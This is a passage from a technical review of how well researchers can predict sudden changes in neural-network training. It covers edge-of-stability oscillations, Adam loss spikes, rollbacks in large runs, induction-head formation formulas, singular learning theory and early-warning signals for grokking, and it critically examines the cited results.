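Here α measures how strongly training tends to increase the sharpness, and β measures how strongly large oscillations reduce it. While *x* is small, *y* rises steadily. Once *y* is positive, *x* changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When *x*² exceeds 2α/β, *y* starts to fall. After *y* drops below zero, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again.

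Damian and colleagues compare this to predators and prey, whose numbers rise and fall in turn. For small cycles, the equations give a period of 2π/(h√(2α)) steps. If h = 0.01 and the sharpness would otherwise rise by 0.1 per step, that is about 140 steps. The full equations closely matched the loss and sharpness of real networks trained on the whole dataset at every step. But they take the rise in sharpness as an input and assume that only one direction is unstable.

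In later work, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen and Damian (2024) average out the step-by-step oscillation to derive an equation for the smooth path of the weights, and show that it predicts long stretches of training very accurately. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes the derivation more rigorous. It explains that the usual method, in which the learning rate shrinks to zero, can't work here because the threshold 2/*h* then becomes too large to reach.

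The central flow holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold, so it misses the overshoot when a network first reaches it. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, which lags behind the sharpness. This reproduces the overshoot and the damped swings that follow, though not perfectly. A researcher using either flow has to keep evaluating the loss and its curvature along the path, so predicting a large training run this way takes a lot of computation.

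Gan's bifurcation theory deals with the flat directions that symmetry creates, which form the floor of a valley in the loss. It separates movement across the valley, where the flip bifurcation occurs, from movement along the floor. If the first Lyapunov coefficient is positive, the oscillation across the valley settles at a limited size while the weights drift along the floor towards places where the valley is less sharp. Gan proves that training converges even with the learning rate exactly at the threshold, provided it starts close enough to the valley floor.

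Simple algebra shows this drift in the two-layer linear network. Its loss for one feature of strength 1 is (1 − *vw*)²/2, and the curvature across the valley floor is *v*² + *w*². With *h* = 0.5, the threshold is 4. At *v* = 2 and *w* = 0.5 the curvature is 4.25, so a small error changes sign and grows by an eighth at each step. If *r* is the current error, 1 − *vw*, each step multiplies the imbalance *v*² − *w*² by 1 − *h*²*r*². Continuous descent would leave the imbalance unchanged, but finite steps shrink it whenever there is an error, and the curvature is lower where the weights are more balanced. The growing oscillation therefore moves the weights to a part of the valley where they are stable.

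These results predict the curvature at which training becomes unstable much better than they predict the step at which this will happen. Gan notes that nobody has explained why the sharpness rises. Random batches make prediction harder. Cohen and colleagues report that under small-batch training the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value, though learning rate and batch size strongly affect its path.

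The learning rate may have more than one critical value. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues treat the neurons in a layer as a cloud of points. They prove that below a certain learning rate, training can stretch and bend this cloud but not merge distinct neurons. Above that rate, neurons can merge, which reduces what the network can express. The result applies to a wide range of networks and update rules.

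### Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers of large language models often see the loss jump and then recover. With Adam, this can happen even if the curvature of the loss never changes. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), Bai, Zhou and colleagues trained a single weight on the loss θ²/2, whose curvature is always 1. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss for any learning rate below 2, but Adam's loss fell smoothly and then spiked even at learning rates far below that.

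The reason is that Adam divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size. As the weight nears the bottom, its gradients shrink, so the divisor shrinks and the effective learning rate grows. Each time, the spike came when the effective rate reached about 38, the value in the table above. A lower learning rate doesn't prevent the spike in this example, because the divisor shrinks further before the spike.

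A brief crossing of the threshold causes only small oscillations. According to Bai and colleagues, a severe spike develops when the running average responds so slowly that the divisor keeps falling after the gradients have begun to rise. Giving recent gradients more weight in the average reduces the spikes. They also propose the curvature along the current gradient as a warning signal, and report that it predicts spikes more accurately than the largest curvature in any direction.

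Records from a large training run show that a measurement that takes less computation gives little warning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes the training of a model with 375 billion weights. Its developers counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent level. They found 376 spikes, including those on stretches of training they later discarded. In the first phase, which was troubled for longer, half of the spikes on stretches kept for the final model lasted four steps or fewer.

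The developers then tested whether the size of the overall gradient predicted these spikes. A rise of one standard deviation over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. Readings from 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably improve the prediction. They don't count the late rise as an independent warning, because it may be part of the spike itself. Since spikes began at very roughly one step in a thousand, even a rise of three standard deviations would leave the probability of a spike at the next step below 1 per cent.

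The developers relied mainly on detecting spikes and undoing them. An automatic monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted training from a saved checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high. The developers went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike.

Some spikes came back when training resumed. After the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555, the developers resumed from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 got training past this point, though more spikes followed a few hundred steps later. Spikes that recur so regularly are unlikely to be independent accidents. For anyone resuming from that checkpoint, the last spike predicted the next one much better than the gradient did.

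The timing of the spikes also fits the 2/*h* threshold in one respect. A falling learning rate raises the threshold, so spikes should become rarer later in the run. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion weights, was the only one whose learning rate fell during the run, and 91 per cent of its spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the other runs, which held the rate constant after warming up, the share was between 43 and 67 per cent. But the smallest model also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

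Researchers still don't know whether the spikes in large training runs have the same cause as those in the simple models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists three possibilities: crossings of the stability boundary, escapes from one valley to another, and "catapults", in which steps that are too long throw the weights into a flatter region. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), which examines the effect of storing numbers with fewer digits, distinguishes the event that triggers a spike from the instability that made the network vulnerable. Removing a bad batch of data may prevent one spike but leave the instability in place.

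### Forecasting a large model from small ones

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) forecast a slower kind of failure in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In this failure, the loss climbs and does not recover. A transformer's attention scores determine how much each token draws on every other token. If the scores become very large, each token draws on only one other, and training can fail.

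Earlier researchers had seen this problem in an image model with 22 billion weights. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in much smaller models by raising the learning rate, so studying it took little compute. They recorded the largest attention score at step 2,000 of runs planned for 100,000 steps and found that every model with a score above 10,000 later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve for how the largest score grew with model size.

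At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the score would exceed 10,000 in the next larger model. They trained this model, which has 4.8 billion weights, and it diverged. Its score was also close to the predicted value. The forecast has clear predictive content because they made it before training the model and it could have been wrong. A developer who assumed the larger model would behave like the next smaller one would have expected it to train normally.

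The forecast is only one success, and a simpler rule might have done as well. Wortsman and colleagues also found that the highest safe learning rate falls as models grow, and extending that trend might have predicted the same failure without measuring attention scores. They did not derive the limit of 10,000 from theory, but they tested it separately by forcing large scores on a network with 10 million weights. The network's loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it did worse than a model with no attention.

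The attention score also shows what to fix. Rescaling two of the quantities that produce the scores keeps them small, and with this change a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Similarly, engineers can use Euler's formula to choose a beam thick enough not to buckle.

Wortsman and colleagues used the same approach to look for a poorly documented problem. They saw that gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and were approaching the size of a tiny constant that Adam adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are that small, the constant makes the updates too small. In a model with 4.8 billion weights, lowering the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

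These methods depend on the larger model behaving like a scaled-up version of the smaller ones. In the *K2-Horizon* runs, the model with 7 billion weights needed 3.9 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the one with 32 billion needed no more than 1.2. A forecast based on size alone, which expected larger models to need more rollbacks, would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

### A threshold for the emergence of concepts

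Yang's *Feature Lottery?* tries to calculate when a network will form distinct concepts. In the clustering model from the first section, a setting β controls how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. The centres begin to separate when β exceeds one divided by the largest variance of the network's activity. If that variance is 4, the threshold is 0.25. Near the threshold, the separation *x* between centres follows the cusp equation with *a* = 0 and *b* proportional to the distance past the threshold.

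On simple artificial data, the calculated threshold matched a direct numerical test to four decimal places. The clusters visibly split when β was about 30 per cent above the threshold, because their separation has to grow from a tiny starting value. When Yang lowered β again, the clusters merged within 4 per cent of the threshold.

The time of the crossing during a network's training depends partly on the clustering model itself. Yang starts β at about 0.08 and lets it change as the clustering model learns, so a different starting value could shift the crossing. For the internal activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model, this starting value was already above the threshold, so there was no crossing to detect.

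Yang also tested the threshold on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. The network learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The table shows the average of three runs for each setting.

| Weight decay | Share of examples used for training | Step of the crossing | Step of the jump in accuracy |
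|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 |
| 0 | 30% | 36 | None within 50,000 steps |

A fifth setting, with a different wrap-round number, crossed at step 39 and jumped at about step 6,600. The crossing came between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs, including the three that never became accurate. An alarm at the crossing would therefore have sounded in every run, so it could not have identified which runs were about to change. The crossing is also not a useful guide to when the jump will come, since the interval between them varied from about 1,200 to 38,000 steps.

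Yang argues that the crossing and the weight decay together predict whether the jump will occur and roughly when. In these runs, the prediction depends almost entirely on the weight decay. Yang fitted a rule to runs at six levels of weight decay, in which the waiting time is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. The theory had predicted that lower weight decay would mean a longer wait, but not the exponent. The paper's own figures show an error of 26 per cent at a weight decay of 0.2, where the rule gives 65,006 steps and the observed average was 88,033, although the paper describes the rule as accurate to about 10 per cent at every level.

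The rule also fails when other settings change. At a weight decay of 1.0, it gives about 9,000 steps, seven times the actual wait when the network trained on half of the examples. The runs without weight decay are weak evidence that the jump would never come, because Yang stopped them at 50,000 steps, and the jump took an average of 147,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1. A better test would use the fitted rule to predict the wait at a new level of weight decay before training at that level.

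A more successful forecast concerned sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a network's activity into many separate features. Yang trained one on activity from Pythia-160M for 20,000 steps and, at step 1,000, ranked its features by purity, the extent to which each responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. The top tenth ended with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47, compared with 0.22 for randomly chosen words. Rankings made before about step 200 had almost no relation to the final ranking.

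This result could save effort by letting researchers pick out promising features after 5 per cent of training. But the forecast comes from an early measurement of purity and doesn't require calculating the threshold. The bifurcation theory predicts that early and late purity should be positively related, but it doesn't predict how strongly.

Yang also proposes using the ratio of β to its threshold as an early warning of trouble in training. In two altered runs of an image network, the ratio diverged from that of a normal run about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. Yang acknowledges choosing the alarm levels afterwards and running each version only once. A developer watching only the ratio also could not have known which altered run to stop. After 50 epochs, one had reached 25 per cent accuracy and the other 70 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the normal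 run.

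## Induction heads and stages in language-model training

The best-studied sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. They form early in training, and researchers have found them in transformers of many sizes, so they can test a formula for when induction heads form against many training runs.

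### What an induction head does

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head calculates its own attention scores. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head uses the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" to make "Dursley" a more likely next word.

This normally takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head, can then pick out tokens whose predecessor matches the current token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it with a random sequence followed by a copy of itself. During the copy, they measure how much attention a head gives to the token that came after the current one in the original sequence.

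Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that learns from context should improve as a text goes on. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every "Mrs" earlier in the text.

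To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching. If the heads were the cause, one-layer models should now improve abruptly too, and deeper models might do so earlier. Both happened. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their learning from context. These experiments tested a prediction about whether the change would occur and whether it would come earlier or later, but not about the exact training step. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and comes from only 14 or 15 saved copies of each model.

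The drop in loss can follow a plateau, as in deep linear networks. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a network trained to choose the right label from examples in its context. It first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen. Its loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

### A formula for the step

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a way to calculate the formation step before training starts. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights and varied two settings: the batch size B, which is the number of passages of text in each step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each passage. They added six models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a public family of language models, and fitted the formula

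step = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. The step comes 23 per cent earlier when the batch size doubles and 35 per cent earlier when the context size doubles. Model size made no measurable difference. The fit covers 35 models, with batches of 4 to 1,024 passages and contexts of 32 to 2,048 tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of settings, running each combination three times from different random starts. The table compares the average formation step with the formula's prediction.

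| Batch size | Context size | Observed step | Step from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

The formula's predictions were always within a factor of 1.6 of the observed value. Runs with the same settings typically differed by 16 per cent or less, so a developer repeating an earlier run would get a better prediction by assuming the same step as last time. The formula is useful when the settings change. It is much more accurate than assuming that induction heads always form after the same number of tokens, because that number ranged from 21 million to 426 million in these runs.

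Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between prediction and observation, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The predicted and observed values are both token counts, so both include the known factor B times C, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. In a fairer test, the formula was fitted to four-fifths of the models at a time and explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in the remaining models' formation steps. But the models left out were chosen at random, so many had the same batch size and context length as a model of a different size used for fitting. All six Pythia models, for example, have the same batch size and context length.

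The formula seems to fail for long contexts. In the table, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens made the step come only 11 per cent earlier. In further runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, heads formed later at the largest context sizes. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer passage makes the earlier token harder to find, but haven't shown that this is the cause.

The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained offer a rough test further outside the range. They used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, for which the formula predicts formation at about step 360, or 0.4 billion tokens. The change actually came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, three to eight times later than a developer relying on the formula would have expected. The comparison is imperfect because the training text was different and the learning rate rose gradually over the first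 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change.

Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all, by training 60 models on artificial text. They varied how often a token repeats an earlier one (its frequency) and how often the repeated token has the same successor as before (its reliability). Heads formed above a boundary of roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

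The required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. This boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text used for training, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, well below the 0.30 required by the formula. Models trained on these passages still formed induction heads, though the heads strengthened more slowly than with longer passages. One possible reason is that every token in the artificial text had the same reliability, whereas some pairs in real text, such as the parts of a name, repeat far more reliably than average.

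### Flat valleys and the local learning coefficient

Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to observed training runs rather than deriving it from the loss. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms inside a network as it trains, want a more general theory. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Thom for the idea that degeneracy in a potential can make a system develop in stages. A minimum of the loss is degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction without changing the loss.

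Their approach rests on singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theory applies to the flat valleys that Thom's theorem excludes, such as the curve of equally good weights in a two-layer linear network. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. Near a minimum, the settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value fill a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

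- If the loss is x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½.
- If the loss is x⁴ and y has no effect, the width is proportional to ε^¼, so λ = ¼.

A flatter valley therefore has a lower λ. Curvature alone cannot distinguish x⁴ from a completely flat direction, because both have zero curvature at the bottom.

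The coefficient is the measure of complexity in the Bayesian score from the first section, where the region with the lowest score gets most of the probability. Watanabe's formula for this score, called the free energy, is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss at the minimum and n is the number of examples. Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 5, while the more complex solution B has a loss of 0.25 and λ = 15.

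| Examples, n | F for A | F for B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334.5 | 353.6 | 190 million to 1 for A |
| 1,400 | 456.2 | 458.7 | 11 to 1 for A |
| 1,500 | 486.6 | 484.7 | 6 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 638.0 | 614.0 | 26 billion to 1 for B |

The preference reverses at about 1,457 examples, although neither valley has weakened or vanished. Critical slowing down would give no warning of such a switch. A forecaster would need to know the loss and complexity of both solutions, including the one the network hasn't reached yet.

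### Polygons in a toy model

In the toy model of superposition, researchers know the solutions in advance. This very small network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs the six. Only one of the six inputs is above zero at a time. The weights for each input form an arrow in a plane, and in the low-loss solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and λ for some of these polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. Under the two-term formula, the switch from pentagon to hexagon comes at about 445 examples. Adding a constant for each region, which depends partly on that region's initial share of the probability, moves the switch to 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual probability distribution, the switch came at about 600.

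This method successfully calculates a threshold from a known potential, as Euler's formula does for the beam. But the threshold is a number of examples, and what switches is a probability distribution over all possible weights. In ordinary training runs, the loss paused at known polygons and dropped between them, and the estimated λ rose as the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues expected this rise from the theory, but they could not use the theory to calculate the training step at which a drop would come.

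### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar stages in a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. To estimate λ at each checkpoint, they moved the weights randomly around their saved values and measured how much the loss rose on average. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, which a network still in training has not reached, but the estimates were stable if the weights stayed close enough to the checkpoint. They set the boundaries between stages at plateaus in the curve of λ.

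| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | To predict from the current token alone |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | To record the previous token, the first half of the induction mechanism |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

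Hoogland and colleagues identified these stages only after training. They smoothed the finished curve, found where it was nearly level, and then looked for matching changes in the model. Runs with different random starts had similar stages, so a developer could use one run to forecast the next. But that is the simple baseline of expecting the same step as last time, which doesn't require λ.

The trade-off between loss and complexity also can't explain the timing of the third stage, in which both fell. A solution with lower loss and lower λ has the lower score at any realistic n, so the growing number of examples doesn't explain why the model took 6,500 steps to start moving towards it. In a second experiment, with a transformer that learned to infer linear relationships from examples, λ fell by 12 in one stage and by 44 in the next while the loss also fell. Hoogland and colleagues note that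 terms missing from the two-term formula may also matter.

During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to pass information to each other, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or the model's output. Monitoring this connection might have given researchers thousands of steps of warning. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished mechanism. Researchers can track λ without knowing what is about to form, though they then have to work out what changed.

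### Are these phase transitions?

In online discussions of developmental interpretability, critics have objected that an S-shaped loss curve is not a phase transition in the physical sense. A skill whose level u grows at the rate u(1 − u) also produces such a curve, without any parameter crossing a critical value. Physicists define phase transitions for systems with a huge number of parts, where the change becomes sharper as the system grows, whereas a single training run is one path through the space of weights.

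Proponents agree that a training run is like a single particle, for which physics has no phase transitions, and that the status of sudden changes during training is unclear. They reply that singular learning theory does define a transition, a switch in the preferred region as the number of samples n grows, and that the same loss surface shapes both this switch and the path of training. They conjecture that most of the changes now called phase transitions in training are related to such switches.

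The toy model supports this conjecture, but it is a network whose solutions researchers can list. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the Bayesian theory and ordinary training is not yet understood. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

The number of examples is a real control parameter, unlike the training step. An experimenter could therefore calculate the critical number for a small network, train separate copies on fixed datasets above and below that size until they stop changing, and see whether they settle into different solutions. A switch near the calculated size would support the conjecture more strongly than another S-shaped curve would. If there were no switch, the copies might have got stuck in the first solution they reached, so the experimenter would also need to start some copies from the second solution.

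### A jump between two checkpoints

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how often researchers save the network. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe a phase transition in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights. For each of 96 documents, they calculated at every layer how easily the document's tokens can be told apart from those of other documents and in how many directions the tokens vary. On a map of these two quantities, eight other trained models ended up in a central region, while most untrained networks drifted away from it.

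Song and colleagues then placed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on the map. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of later-layer states in the central region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. A second measure, which tracks how far each layer continues the previous layer's movement, fell from about 0.5 to about zero. A third measure, which tracks whether the paths of different documents converge, turned positive without a jump.

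Pythia's developers released no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken one step or more than a hundred. For example, a smooth S-shaped rise centred on step 384 that takes 110 steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent would be at 0.6 per cent at step 256 and 99.4 per cent at step 512. An instantaneous jump would look almost the same at those two checkpoints.

Song and colleagues plot the training step on a logarithmic scale, which also affects how sudden the change looks. Each doubling takes up the same width, so the 256 steps in this gap look as wide as the 48,000 steps between the checkpoints at 48,000 and 96,000, and a change spread over those later steps would look just as steep. On an ordinary scale, the gap would take up less than 0.2 per cent of the run's 143,000 steps, and almost any change within it would look like a vertical line.

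The share of states in the central region is a threshold measure, like the scoring rule in the balance-scale experiments, so it could jump even if the states drift steadily. It also doesn't reliably separate trained from untrained networks. At step 0, 89 per cent of the states were already in the central region, and Song and colleagues had to use the second measure to classify that checkpoint as untrained. They drew the map from other models before applying it to Pythia, which is better than fitting it to the same run, but they did not forecast when the change would happen.

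The formula for induction heads gives a step of about 390 for Pythia's settings, which falls in the same gap between checkpoints. This doesn't show that the two changes are the same, and the formula was fitted partly to Pythia models. The missing checkpoints also weaken the finding that model size makes no difference. Above 350 million weights, all the evidence comes from Pythia models with checkpoints released at the same training steps, so differences of a hundred steps between sizes could have gone unnoticed.

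Researchers could fill the gap with little computation by retraining a Pythia model for its first 600 steps, about 0.4 per cent of a full run, and saving a checkpoint every ten steps from step 200. If they did this for several model sizes, with several random starts each, they could also test the physicist's criterion by checking whether the change takes fewer steps in larger models. For a model with new settings, they could use the formula to estimate when to start saving checkpoints more often, allowing for a large error with long contexts.

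## Grokking and the alarms raised before it

Induction heads leave a visible bump in the training loss as they form, but grokking doesn't. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, then thousands of steps later suddenly becomes accurate on new ones. Its training loss and accuracy hardly change in between, which makes grokking an attractive test for early warning signals. Researchers proposed several such signals in 2026.

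### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles. In a typical recent experiment, from Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a transformer with about 290,000 weights learned modular addition from half of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 96. It reached 90 per cent accuracy on the other half after about 2,900 steps. With a lower learning rate, weaker weight decay and an extra layer, grokking took about 570,000 steps. Xu also tried two more complicated formulas. On one of them, a³ + ab, the network never got past 78 per cent accuracy.

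In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network did modular addition and used that mechanism to build measures of its progress during training. They found that progress inside the network was much more gradual than the accuracy curve suggests. According to Gning and Dohmatob's *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), these measures divide training into three stages, in which the network memorises the examples, builds the general mechanism and then removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on new examples jumps late in this sequence, after the network has built most of the mechanism. A researcher who knew the mechanism could therefore have followed its growth during the plateau, but Nanda and colleagues needed a fully trained network to find it.

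Grokking doesn't always happen, and it doesn't always last. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, points out that researchers usually report it from single training runs. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), two standard grokking networks fell back to chance on new examples when trained for far longer than usual, though they still got every training example right.

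### What determines whether and when it happens

Gning and Dohmatob study a model simple enough to calculate the delay. Each example has one useful feature of strength ε, whose sign always gives the right answer, and *d* noise features unrelated to the answer. Among *n* examples, some of the noise will match the answers by chance, and the network can quickly use those matches to memorise the examples. The useful feature takes longer to learn because its influence depends on the product of two weights, as in the linear networks described earlier.

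Let θ be the contribution of the useful feature to the network's answer, which starts at a small value and can rise to 1. Once the noise weights have settled,

dθ/ds = θ(1 − β − θ)

Here β is the weight decay divided by ερ, where ρ = 1 − *d*/*n*. One unit of *s* is 1/(2ερ) units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). Without weight decay, this is the skill from the first section that grows at the rate u(1 − u), so critical slowing down would give no warning.

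The following times come from their formula, using 400 examples and 360 noise features, as in one of their experiments, and a starting θ of 0.001. θ must reach 0.83 for the network to get 95 per cent of new examples right.

| Feature strength ε | Weight decay | β | Time to 95 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 520 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5,200 |
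| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | Never |

A feature one-tenth as strong takes ten times as long to learn. Starting θ at one-tenth the value adds 2.3 units of *s*, or about 1,150 units of time for the weaker feature. The wait also grows as the number of noise features approaches the number of examples. If noise features outnumber examples and there is no weight decay, the network memorises everything and stays at chance on new examples. In simulations, the formula correctly predicted which networks would reach the target, and its predicted times agreed with the simulated ones.

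Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in this model, and it lengthens the delay before grokking occurs. In Yang's experiments on modular addition, more weight decay shortened the delay. The results don't conflict, since the networks and tasks are different, but they show that a rule about weight decay found in one kind of network needs testing before anyone applies it to another.

Like the formula for linear networks, this one predicts before training starts when the change will happen, but only given the strength of the useful feature and how much the network initially relies on it. Nobody knows these values for modular addition or language. The model also receives the useful feature as an input, whereas a real network has to construct it. Researchers therefore look for something they can measure during training.

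### An alarm based on the order of two batches

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes measuring whether the order of two training batches matters. Starting from the current weights, take a small step using batch A and then one using batch B. Go back to the start and take the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients were the same everywhere, both routes would end at the same point. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps:

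defect = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|step A| × |step B|)

where θ now stands for all the network's weights. Xu's alarm sounds when the median of five such measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

Xu tested it on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets outputs how deeply nested each position in a string is. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked. In the remaining SCAN run, the network grokked at step 2,500 without any alarm.

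In the SCAN runs at two of the five learning rates, the lead times are often long, but they vary so much that an alarm is little help in predicting when grokking will occur.

| Learning rate | Step of the alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| 0.0001 | 700 | 6,500 |
| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 7,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 7,200 |

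At the higher learning rate, the alarm sounded at step 1,500 in two runs, which grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. At the lower rate, all three networks grokked within 700 steps of one another, so a developer could have predicted the step well from an earlier run, and the alarm would not have improved the prediction. On the Dyck task with a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 in all three runs, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

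Xu suggests that once the defect has risen, grokking will follow within a predictable window. For SCAN, the fitted law is

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

where *t* is the step at which the network groks. But *t* is what the developer wants to know, and the lead is *t* minus the step of the alarm, so the unknown date is on both sides. An alarm at step 1,500 fits two dates, about 4,700 and 29,300. The latest alarm that fits any date at all comes at about step 2,400, so an alarm at step 3,000 fits none. Yet the slowest SCAN run had its alarm at exactly step 3,000 and grokked at step 115,000. For that run, the law gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, which would put the alarm some 24,600 steps before training began.

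The law nevertheless fits the 11 runs very closely, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.990. This is mostly because the alarm comes early in nearly every run, so the lead is almost the whole of *t* and the two must rise together. If an alarm had simply gone off at step 1,000 in each run, regardless of what the network was doing, its lead times would fit the same kind of law with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. Xu treats an exponent above 1 as evidence of a universal property of grokking, but this fixed alarm also gives an exponent above 1.

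The lead times also depend on what counts as grokking. The runs above count as grokked once accuracy has stayed at 98 per cent or more for three evaluations in a row. Later in the paper, Xu uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95 per cent. This shortens the average lead from about 5,800 steps to 2,000 for the three SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and from about 4,700 to 800 for the three Dyck runs. An operator worried about a new ability would presumably care about the earlier step.

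The most important question is whether the alarm also goes off in runs that never grok. Xu reports "no false positives" in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked. A false positive would be an alarm in one of those runs, and Xu doesn't count alarms in them. Xu's earlier paper gives reason to expect some, because the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic runs that never generalised, far beyond the tenfold threshold. An alarm would also have required a defect above 20, and the growth figures alone don't show whether those runs reached that level.

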